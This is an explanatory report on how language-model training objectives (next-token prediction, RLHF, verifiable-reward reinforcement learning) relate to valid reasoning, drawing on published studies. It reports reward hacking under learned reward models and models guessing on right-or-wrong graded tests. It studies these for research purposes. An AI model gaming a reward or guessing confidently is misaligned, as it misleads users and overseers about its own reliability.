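# Do the training objectives of language models conflict with logical reasoning?

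## What do the training objectives reward, and what is correct reasoning?

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes probabilities for what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, to improve a score. The formula for that score is the training objective. For most of training, the score measures how well the model predicts existing text. In later stages, it measures how much reward the model's own answers earn. Neither score is defined in terms of logic, which concerns which conclusions follow from which premises. Yet models trained this way write long arguments, many of them correct. The rest of this report examines how far the objectives account for this and where they work against it.

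### Predicting the next token

Software called a tokenizer first splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Researchers call the intermediate text a model generates before its answer a chain of thought.

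The probability of a whole text is the product of these single predictions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, states this rule, which for a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, with θ standing for all the weights, comes to:

$$P_\theta(\text{text}) = P_\theta(x_1) \times P_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1) \times P_\theta(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) \times \cdots \times P_\theta(x_T \mid \text{all earlier tokens})$$

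Training text comes with its own answer key, since the token that really came next is there in the document. The cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{-\log P_\theta(x_1) - \log P_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1) - \cdots - \log P_\theta(x_T \mid \text{all earlier tokens})}{T}$$

A text might read, "All whales are mammals. All mammals breathe air. Therefore all whales breathe air." If the model gives the last word, "air", a probability of 0.6, that word adds 0.51 to the sum (using natural logarithms). It adds 3.0 at a probability of 0.05 and nothing at a probability of 1.

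Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For each weight, the computer calculates a slope, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times with fresh batches of text. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the list of weights, ∇L is the list of slopes, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Lambert gives a peak learning rate of 0.0003 for the pretraining of OLMo 2, an open model. The procedure only finds small changes that make the training text more probable, without examining what the weights compute.

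This loss weights all tokens equally, so a comma counts as much as any token in the conclusion of a proof. Its average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. If 30 per cent of the writers in that data commit the same fallacy after a certain set of premises, the model with the lowest possible loss gives the fallacy a probability of 30 per cent after those premises.

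In the formula, the model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of the actual document, a method called teacher forcing. For example, suppose the training data contains "12 × 13 = 120 + 36 = 156". When the model predicts "156", its input contains the correct "120 + 36", even if the model would have written "120 + 26" on its own. Teacher forcing is efficient because a single pass over a document can train all its predictions at once. After training, however, the model has to continue from what it has already written, including any mistakes. Some researchers argue that this difference leaves models bad at planning.

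### The stages of training

Pretraining applies the cross-entropy loss to an enormous body of text. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the base model's data came from web pages and e-books. Developers often finish with midtraining, a phase that applies the same loss to a smaller and better selection of text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose midtraining mix was chosen to "jump-start reasoning".

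The result is a base model, which continues text. Lambert's example is the prompt "What is the capital of France?", to which a base model may respond with further questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since lists of quiz questions look like that. Fine-tuning on worked answers changes this. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and continue training with the same cross-entropy loss, but leave the instruction tokens out of the sum, so the model is trained to predict only the responses. Teacher forcing still applies, which is why the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) calls these updates "teacher-forced". The amount of data has grown quickly, by Lambert's figures from about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, to about a million for the later open recipe Tülu 3.

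Many qualities of a good response are easier to recognise than to demonstrate. For these, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a numerical score r that reproduces their choices. The usual assumption is that the probability of preferring response y₁ to response y₂ for a prompt x depends only on the difference between their scores:

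$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a response that leads by 2 points has a probability of about 0.88. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The reward is an estimate of what the judges like, which includes several qualities at once. Lambert observes that people who evaluate answers quickly often find the longer one more thorough or trustworthy, and that RLHF therefore tends to make models more verbose.

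Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes the judges. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function, an ordinary program that marks a response right or wrong. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented case. For mathematics problems, the model has to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, and a rule compares it with the known answer. For programming problems, the response is checked with a compiler and a set of test cases. A second, equally weighted reward checks that the model has put its reasoning between the designated tags, but does not check the reasoning itself. A reward that depends only on the final answer is called an outcome reward.

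Some developers avoid learned reward models, even though these could at least look at the reasoning steps. Guo and colleagues found that a learned reward model led to reward hacking during large-scale training, meaning that the language model drifted towards responses that scored well without being better. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a more mundane reason. A program could unambiguously check the responses to all its training prompts, so a reward model could only have added noise.

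Training recipes use much the same methods but vary in the order and number of stages. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RLVR to the base model without fine-tuning it first, then built the released DeepSeek-R1 through alternating rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and using their outputs to train a single final model.

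### From a mark to a change in the weights

A program that returns 1 or 0 says nothing about which weights to change. The most widely documented method for bridging the gap is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Guo and colleagues used. For each question q the model writes a group of G different responses, y₁ to y_G; for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, G was 16. The verifier gives each a reward rᵢ. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

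$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If 4 of the 16 responses are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one response is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The standard deviation is then zero, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

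The advantage then multiplies a gradient. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give the update in simplified form:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid q)$$

Here J is the expected reward, which training raises, and π_θ(yᵢ | q) is the probability the model gives to response yᵢ after question q. Training makes each response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can go and penalises distance from a reference model.

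The formula is closely related to next-token prediction, because the logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative average of those same logarithms. Fine-tuning on a worked answer is the same update applied to text the model didn't write, with the multiplier fixed at 1. RLVR uses the model's own text, so each token follows the model's earlier tokens, including any mistakes, and the multiplier can be negative.

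But each response has only one multiplier, so an outcome reward reinforces every token of a successful response equally, including the tokens of a wrong step. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates advantages token by token, using an extra model that predicts the eventual reward from a partial response. The DeepSeek-R1 supplement explains that this works poorly for long chains of thought because the language model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start, which makes a partial response weak evidence about the result. Even a perfect estimate would measure only future reward, not whether the latest step follows from the ones before.

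### Validity, believability and the right answer

An argument is valid when its premises could not all be true and its conclusion false. Whether the premises are in fact true does not come into it:

> All birds can fly. Penguins are birds. Therefore penguins can fly.

This argument is valid, but its conclusion is false because its first premise is false. Multi-step reasoning is valid when each step follows from the premises and the earlier steps.

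Believability belongs to the conclusion and depends on what people know about the world:

> All roses are flowers. Some flowers fade quickly. Therefore some roses fade quickly.

Almost everyone would accept the conclusion, but it does not follow from the premises, which could still be true if the only flowers that fade quickly were poppies.

The word "plausible" can mean believable in this sense, or it can mean that a string of words is a likely continuation of a text. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, use "linguistic plausibility" only for the statistical sense. A continuation can be likely without being believable. For example, textbooks sometimes print a wrong solution to explain the error, and on such a page an unbelievable conclusion can be the most likely next line. Pretraining optimises statistical plausibility, and researchers disagree about whether doing that well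 requires valid inference.

Correctness of the final answer is a relation between a response and a question that has an answer key:

> All whales are mammals. All mammals breathe air. Do all whales breathe air?

"Yes" is correct. A model that writes "Yes" and nothing else has given a correct answer and no argument, valid or invalid. It could also reach the same answer like this:

> All whales live in the sea. Some animals that live in the sea breathe air. Therefore all whales breathe air. Yes.

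The answer is correct and the conclusion is true and believable, but the reasoning is invalid, because what is true of some sea animals need not be true of all whales. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this possibility as a basic limitation of final-answer rewards, since a model can be right "through flawed logic or fortunate errors".

Wen and colleagues define one indicator that equals 1 when the chain of thought is logically accurate and complete, and another that equals 1 when the answer is correct. They set the reward equal to the second. If the invalid whale argument is one of the four correct responses in the earlier group of 16, its advantage is +1.73, the same as that of a response with valid reasoning from the two premises. A response with valid reasoning that ends in "No" by mistake gets −0.58, and the update makes all its tokens less probable, including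 those in the valid steps.

Neither the cross-entropy loss nor the outcome reward includes a term for validity. The loss depends on the probabilities of tokens, and the reward depends on whether the model's answer matches an answer key. Developers can add a process reward, which depends on the correctness of the intermediate steps. Shao and colleagues, for instance, trained a verifier model to score proofs 1, 0.5 or 0 for rigour. The objective then includes the verifier's score, so it rewards rigour only to the extent that the verifier judges proofs accurately.

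If training still moves a model towards valid reasoning, the cause must lie elsewhere, and there are three candidates. The first is the data, because a model that can work out the next lines of correct proofs is better at predicting a corpus that contains many of them. The second is the reward, provided that valid steps lead to right answers more often than invalid ones do. The third is gradient descent itself, because many different rules usually fit the same examples, and gradient descent arrives at one it can reach by small steps.

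The rule a model learns need not be the logical one. Chan and colleagues discuss a prompt that researchers have used to study syllogisms in language models: "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The valid continuation is C. A model could get there by linking A to C through B, or by a shortcut such as "write the letter that has occurred only once", which fits the examples without performing the inference. Both methods give the same loss on this prompt. On "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", the shortcut still produces C, but that conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

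## Does predicting text well require reasoning well?

A shortcut and a genuine inference can have the same loss on one prompt. Over a whole body of text, however, the average loss is lowest for a model whose probabilities match the text, mistakes included. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, restate the standard identity behind this. If r is the distribution of the training text and p_θ is the model's distribution, the expected loss on a whole text is

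$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = H(r) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

H(r) is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows r exactly. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the text. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Training can reduce only this second term.

Suppose that the same premises occur many times in a corpus. In 60 per cent of these texts the writer goes on to the valid conclusion, and in the other 40 per cent to a tempting conclusion that doesn't follow. Treat each conclusion as a single token. A model that gives the valid one probability q and the tempting one 1 − q has an average loss at this point of

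$$L(q) = -0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve is zero at q = 0.6, where the loss is 0.673 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that reasons almost perfectly, giving the valid conclusion a probability of 99 per cent and the fallacy 1 per cent, has a loss of 1.848 nats. Its loss is close to zero on each sound text but 4.6 nats on each fallacy. Gradient descent would therefore change its weights to make the fallacy more likely.

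The output also depends on how the program picks tokens. If it draws them at random according to the probabilities, the 60/40 model reaches the valid conclusion six times out of ten. If it always picks the most likely token, which is a common setting, the model reaches the valid conclusion every time and outperforms the writers it learned from. If only 40 per cent of the writers reason validly, the lowest possible loss is still 0.673 nats, but a program that always picks the most likely token produces the fallacy every time.

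These proportions also vary with context, because the model's probabilities depend on all the preceding text. Writers might draw the valid conclusion from the same premises 95 per cent of the time in logic textbooks and 20 per cent of the time in angry comment threads, and a good predictor would learn both figures.

### Valid conclusions as by-products

Chan and colleagues conclude that when a base model produces a valid argument, the validity is incidental. They compare testing such a model's reasoning to testing whether a tumour classifier can tell a patient's gender from a scan. The tumour classifier might do better with young patients than with old ones, but this would reveal little about a classifier trained to predict gender.

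Their case study imagines a model with only two circuits, both of which earlier researchers had found in real language models. A circuit is a group of a network's components that together perform one identifiable task. The first circuit handles sentences such as "John and Mary went out, and John gave a bottle to". It lists the names, suppresses the one that has already occurred twice and outputs the other, "Mary". The second, called an induction head, repeats earlier sequences. If "Potter" followed "Harry" once, the circuit makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry". Now give this model the following text:

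> If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,

Ann's name has occurred twice and Sam's once, so the first circuit outputs "Sam", and the second adds "made dinner". The conclusion is valid. The same two circuits also give valid conclusions for certain arguments with "either … or", "and" and "if and only if". But consider a small change:

> If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore,

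Now the repeated name is Sam's, and the model writes "Ann had lunch". This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since Sam might have made dinner even if Ann had not had lunch.

Chan and colleagues then gave 7,600 prompts of each form to 13 open base models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Most of the models completed most prompts of both forms as the two circuits would. One small model, Gemma 3 1B, usually gave the expected conclusion to the valid prompts but not to the invalid ones. The outlying models' other answers tended to be garbled versions of the expected conclusion, such as "Ann had dinner", so Gemma had not detected the fallacy.

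The experiment is better evidence about what base models write than about what they can infer. The researchers compared outputs and did not check whether these circuits had produced them. The invalid prompt also ends in "Therefore", which calls for a conclusion, and a person who writes "Therefore" after those two premises is probably about to commit the fallacy. Even a model that could recognise the fallacy would lower its loss by predicting it. The prompts are at least neutral in content, unlike the believable but invalid syllogisms that other researchers use to test whether beliefs override logical form. Chan and colleagues' main point survives this criticism and in a way depends on it. They argue that a base model's output alone cannot show whether the model reasoned badly or correctly predicted someone else's bad reasoning.

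Choosing high-quality text for pretraining should favour correct reasoning, but Chan and colleagues argue that such text includes the wrong solutions that textbooks print to explain an error. In the pretraining data of OLMo 2, they found a passage on a common mistake in applying supply and demand, and another that derives a wrong solution to a problem in Bayesian inference. A base model trained on such pages may answer a multiple-choice question with a wrong option and then explain why that option is wrong.

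This reply shows that a model trained on good data is still predicting text rather than trying to be correct, but it does less to show that good data does not improve reasoning. Textbooks usually flag deliberate mistakes beforehand, so a good predictor can learn to expect errors mainly after such warnings. Chan and colleagues themselves cite work in which adding questions with worked reasoning to the pretraining data improved a model's reasoning, and the benefit lasted through later training. They also accept that correctness is a fair test after fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning examples always show a successful response after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. In terms of the earlier example, fine-tuning moves the proportions from 60/40 towards 100/0 after that marker.

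### What a better predictor has to compute

Those who think predicting text well does require reasoning point out that people were reasoning when they wrote much of the text. To give the valid conclusion a probability of 60 per cent, a model has to identify which conclusion is valid, and it cannot do this from memory when the premises are unfamiliar.

Suppose ten conclusions look equally possible on the surface, but 60 per cent of writers give the valid one and the other 40 per cent all make the same mistake. A model that cannot tell the conclusions apart gives each a probability of 10 per cent, and its expected loss is 2.303 nats. A model that can work out the valid conclusion, but not the mistake, does best by giving the valid one 60 per cent and sharing the rest equally among the other nine, which lowers the loss to 1.552. If it can also identify the mistaken conclusion, the loss falls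 to 0.673. Prediction therefore favours learning both the logic, which lowers the loss by 0.75 nats even though 40 per cent of the writers get it wrong, and the typical errors, which lower it by another 0.88.

Arithmetic is a stronger example, because a model could not memorise enough answers. There are 81 trillion ordered pairs of seven-digit numbers, more than five times the number of tokens in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining data. A model has to multiply to predict their products reliably. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) call such facts systematic, meaning that a learner can predict them from underlying rules even if they are not in the training data. Their example is 572 < 120523. The steps of a correct proof are also systematic, so being able to derive them helps a model predict them.

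This argument is about the lowest losses, which a real model may not come close to reaching. A model can greatly reduce its loss by learning grammar, topics and style. Few tokens in most text depend on a difficult inference, so a model can predict well on average and still fail on nearly all of those tokens.

Finished text also leaves out much of the work behind it. A mathematician may fill a notebook and publish half a page. Kalai and Vempala note that splitting a document into next-token predictions makes no difference only if one ignores the computation they require. They compare this to writing a book, which one could do in a single pass from the first word to the last, although authors usually revise many times. A model that predicts the first line of a published proof may need to do in one step the work that took the mathematician weeks.

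### Why intermediate steps help

A chain of thought gives a model more steps in which to compute. It can also help the model connect facts that appear in different documents. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example of the climate of France's capital. An encyclopaedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect France directly with the climate of Paris. A model can make better use of both pages if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

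In general, let A be what the model knows, C what it has to estimate, and B an intermediate variable. If A tells us nothing further about C once B is known, then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

Suppose each variable is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, B matches A in 90 per cent of cases, and C matches B in 90 per cent. C then matches A with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If A and C never occur in the same training text, a model has no direct evidence for moving its estimate of this probability away from 0.5, but it can get close to 0.82 by inferring B from A and then C from B. Prystawski and colleagues proved that, in chains of this kind, inferring the intermediate variables first gives a less biased estimate than predicting directly, for a learner that minimises cross-entropy plus a term that pulls its probabilities towards equality.

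They then tested the idea on ten artificial worlds, each a network of 100 variables with values of 0 or 1. They trained a small transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) on lines such as "X42=1". Each training text listed variables from just one neighbourhood of the network, and the researchers kept 25 pairs of strongly related variables in each world from appearing together. After training, they asked the model for the probability of one member of a pair given the other. Its estimates were more accurate when it first generated intermediate variables that it selected itself, and nearly as accurate as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones, but irrelevant variables did not help.

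The benefit of intermediate steps depended on the data. They made little difference when each text contained nearly all the variables. In another condition, the researchers took the neighbourhoods from a different network, so the variables that appeared together in a text often had little influence on each other. The model's estimates then moved towards the overall frequency of each value, because it had learned no reliable links to chain together. Local data also made learning faster. A model that learned from neighbourhoods and wrote intermediate steps was accurate after about 120 million tokens. A model that answered directly needed over three times as much training to match it, even though its texts included the pairs in question.

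This is good evidence that next-token prediction alone can produce useful chains of inference and reach conclusions that no training text contains. But the inferences are probabilistic, and become deductive only if every link holds without exception. The artificial texts were also sampled directly from the true distribution, so they included nothing like the errors of the 40 per cent of writers who commit the fallacy.

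### When growing certainty means growing correctness

Training on real text does not guarantee this, and a chain of thought can make a model more certain without making it more correct. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues measure certainty by the entropy of the model's probabilities for the final answer, which is high when the probabilities are spread out and low when one answer dominates. Suppose a model gives each of four options a probability of 25 per cent, and a misleading step then raises a wrong option to 90 per cent, with the rest split equally among the other three. The entropy falls from 1.39 to 0.43 nats, but the probability of the right answer also falls, from 25 to about 3 per cent.

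The stepwise informativeness assumption is the condition that rules this out on average. Let δ_k be the fall in entropy at step k and Δ*_k the rise in the log-probability of the right answer. The assumption is that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_k^{*} \,\big|\, \delta_k > 0\big] \ge \varepsilon_k > 0$$

Steps that make the model more certain also make the right answer more likely, on average. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues argue that solutions written by people tend to narrow down the answer as they go along. They prove that if a model matches this text closely enough, its steps also carry information about its own answers. Those answers may still be wrong, because a fallacious argument can predict its conclusion just as well as a sound argument can.

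To see how often certainty and correctness go together, the researchers tested 16 open models. At regular points in each chain of thought they sampled 16 continuations to estimate the answer probabilities. They then calculated the correlation between the entropy and the negative log-probability of the right answer. A positive value means that the two fall together, so the model becomes more correct as it becomes more certain. These are some of their averages for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and for algebra problems from the harder MATH benchmark:

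| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, instruction-tuned | MATH, base | MATH, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

Two of the base models became more certain of wrong answers on GSM8K, and instruction tuning reversed this. The Qwen base models are exceptions, possibly because of their pretraining data. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier Qwen report as an example of developers mixing instruction data into pretraining. In a more controlled test, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Gemma 2 2B on worked GSM8K solutions. The correlation on GSM8K test questions rose from negative to positive during training. Fine-tuning used the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so the change came from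 the data.

The correlation does not always hold on hard problems. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of 0.80 on GSM8K but −0.77 on MATH. The researchers attribute such failures to problems beyond a model's abilities, but they limited each chain of thought to 600 tokens, which may have cut this model off early. Even a high correlation does not show that the reasoning steps were valid, because it concerns final answers.

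### Errors that correct text does not prevent

Most of the errors so far could come from errors in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that prediction can produce errors even when every training text is correct. They do this by comparing generating statements with the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is correct.

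Divide all plausible-looking texts into a set 𝒱 of correct ones and a set ℰ of errors. (The authors call the first set "valid", but they mean any acceptable response, including "I don't know".) Now set a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|ℰ|, where |ℰ| is the number of possible errors. Let err_iiv be the share of the test that it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and let err be the probability that the model generates an error when it writes freely. Then

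$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution. It measures one kind of miscalibration. Minimising cross-entropy tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, the model could lower its loss just by scaling its probabilities for those statements up or down.

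The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to fail the test. When the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|ℰ|. The error makes up 1/(2|ℰ|) of the test, so it is at least twice as common in the model's output. When the model rejects correct statements, it has given them too little probability. But if δ is small, the total probability of everything it rejects is still about right. Correct statements can contribute at most |𝒱|/|ℰ| to that total, so errors must make up the rest. For example, if the model misclassifies 10 per cent of the test, |𝒱|/|ℰ| is 0.01 and δ is 0.02, then at least 17 per cent of what it generates is wrong.

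Birthdays are the standard example, because no rule connects a name with a date. If the training data doesn't contain someone's birthday, a model can't tell the right date from 364 wrong ones. Kalai and Vempala had already linked such errors to facts that appear only once in the training data, in a simpler setting without prompts or "I don't know" responses. The share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how often a new text will contain a fact that the training data lacks. By this reasoning, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

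This argument does not apply to valid inferences, because their conclusions follow from the premises by a rule that also covers new cases. Kalai and Vempala state that there is no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong. A model could therefore invent birthdays and still reason without error about the dates it is given.

The general bound still applies to reasoning. If a model cannot tell correct steps from incorrect ones, for whatever reason, it will also generate incorrect ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, gives the example of counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Counting is systematic, but V3 was a poor model for the task, partly because it processes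 tokens rather than letters. The bound shows that poor judgement leads to errors, but it does not guarantee that a model which judges well on the test will produce sound arguments.

### Why guessing pays

Later training can make a model say when it doesn't know, which gives up some calibration in exchange for fewer errors. But most tests discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, "I don't know" is never the best response, since even a wild guess has some chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead loses L points, a model with a probability p of being right expects to score p − L(1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1 point, guessing is worthwhile only if the model has more than a 50 per cent chance of being right. With a penalty of 3, the chance must be above 75 per cent.

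OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, illustrates the effect with SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy alone, despite making almost three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading.

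In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71 to 61 per cent, though its average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error carried a penalty of 1. The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question and had the models choose the better of their two answers when there was no penalty. With these changes, the remedy helped all four models under every rule. Without the remedy, the models were so overconfident that they would have scored higher by never answering when the penalty was 3 or 9.

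Right-or-wrong grading has the same effect when it is used as a training reward. A program that marks mathematics answers gives "I could not solve this" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model can score higher by ending a failed argument with a guess. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining in RLVR reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives 1 point for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. After this training, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55 per cent of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on those it did answer rose from 22 to 40 per cent. It answered about 18 per cent of all the questions correctly, a few points fewer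 than before.

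## Why can training on correct solutions fail to teach planning?

The standard defence of next-token prediction is based on the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The rule holds for any distribution over texts, including proofs and plans whose writers knew the ending before they began. A model that matched all these probabilities would produce the same texts as those writers, and just as often, even though it writes one token at a time.

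Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accept the rule, which establishes that some next-token predictor can represent the distribution (expressivity). But they point out that it does not establish that gradient descent will find this predictor with a realistic amount of data and computing power (learnability).

### Errors that add up

A common objection to next-token prediction is that small errors accumulate. If a model picks a wrong token with probability ε at every step, then

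$$P(\text{no errors in } L \text{ tokens}) = (1-\varepsilon)^{L}$$

If each token independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that a 200-token response has no errors is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.134, so more than 86 per cent of responses contain an error. At 1,000 tokens, only about one response in 23,000 would have no errors. Yet models often reach the right answer after chains of thought much longer than 1,000 tokens, so the formula must be incomplete.

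The formula rests on three assumptions. The first is that errors are independent and occur at the same rate in every response. If a model instead makes no errors on half the questions and has an error rate of 2 per cent per token on the other half, the average is still 1 per cent, but the model gets 51 per cent of the 200-token responses entirely right instead of 13 per cent. The second assumption is that only one response is acceptable, although a proof can begin with "Let" or "Suppose" and be equally good. The third is that the model never corrects itself, so a response with a slip in line 3 and a correction in line 4 counts as a failure.

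Bachmann and Nagarajan add that a separate program could check the output for errors and have the model try again. This would work only if the model usually predicted the next token well, which is also an assumption behind the formula. Their main argument is that for some problems, training on correct solutions doesn't produce such a model.

### A path with one hard choice

Their example is a path-star graph, in which several arms lead away from a central node. Here is one with five arms:

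> 7 → 12 → 30 → 5 → 41
> 
> 7 → 23 → 9 → 88 → 16
> 
> 7 → 64 → 2 → 37 → 50
> 
> 7 → 81 → 19 → 73 → 28
> 
> 7 → 45 → 66 → 3 → 94

The model receives the 20 arrows as pairs of numbers in random order, not laid out in arms like this. After the pairs come the start, 7, and a goal, say 28, and the model has to write the path 7, 81, 19, 73, 28. The numbers are arbitrary labels that change with each example, so remembering where 28 was last time doesn't help.

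The problem is easy to solve backward from 28. The only arrow to 28 comes from 73, the only arrow to 73 comes from 19, and the only arrow to 19 comes from 81. A model that traced the path back this way before writing anything would start correctly, with 81.

But during training the model receives the correct path so far with each prediction, which makes most of the work unnecessary:

| Node to predict | Path revealed so far | What the model has to do |
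|---|---|---|
| 81 | 7 | Trace the path back from 28 |
| 19 | 7, 81 | Find the arrow that starts at 81 |
| 73 | 7, 81, 19 | Find the arrow that starts at 19 |
| 28 | 7, 81, 19, 73 | Find the arrow that starts at 73, or copy the goal |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the look-up in the last three rows the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. The model learns this look-up quickly, so the loss on those three nodes and their contribution to the gradient fall almost to zero. After that, the model can learn to trace paths back only from the loss on the first node, 81.

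One node provides too little signal for the model to learn to plan. To find node 81, the model has to chain three look-ups, and if any of them is wrong it ends up at an unrelated node. If it could use any of ten operations at each step, there would be 1,000 combinations, only one of them correct. A combination with two correct steps would score no better than one with none, so the loss gives gradient descent almost no indication that it is getting closer. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the search grows exponentially with the number of steps. They note an exception for a model that tends to repeat the same operation at every step, which in this example would have only ten possibilities to try.

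On a new graph, a model that hasn't learned to trace back can do no better than give each of the five neighbours of 7 a probability of 20 per cent. Its loss on the first node is then 1.61 nats, while a model that planned would have a loss of zero. So the lowest loss here requires correct reasoning, unlike in the example of the writers who commit a fallacy 40 per cent of the time, but gradient descent doesn't reach that loss.

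### What the experiments found

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on 200,000 graphs of the same shape and tested it on new ones. They used two transformers, a small one trained from scratch and a pretrained GPT-2 Large, as well as Mamba, a model with a different architecture. These are the percentages of correct paths on graphs with five arms, each path containing five nodes including the start:

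| Model | Standard training | Reversed path | No revealed path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 19.1 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| Mamba | 20.2 | 99.1 | 0 |

With standard training, all three models did about as well as picking an arm at random. They were right about half the time with two arms and about a tenth of the time with ten. By the end of training, they reproduced the training paths perfectly, so they must have memorised the first nodes of those paths.

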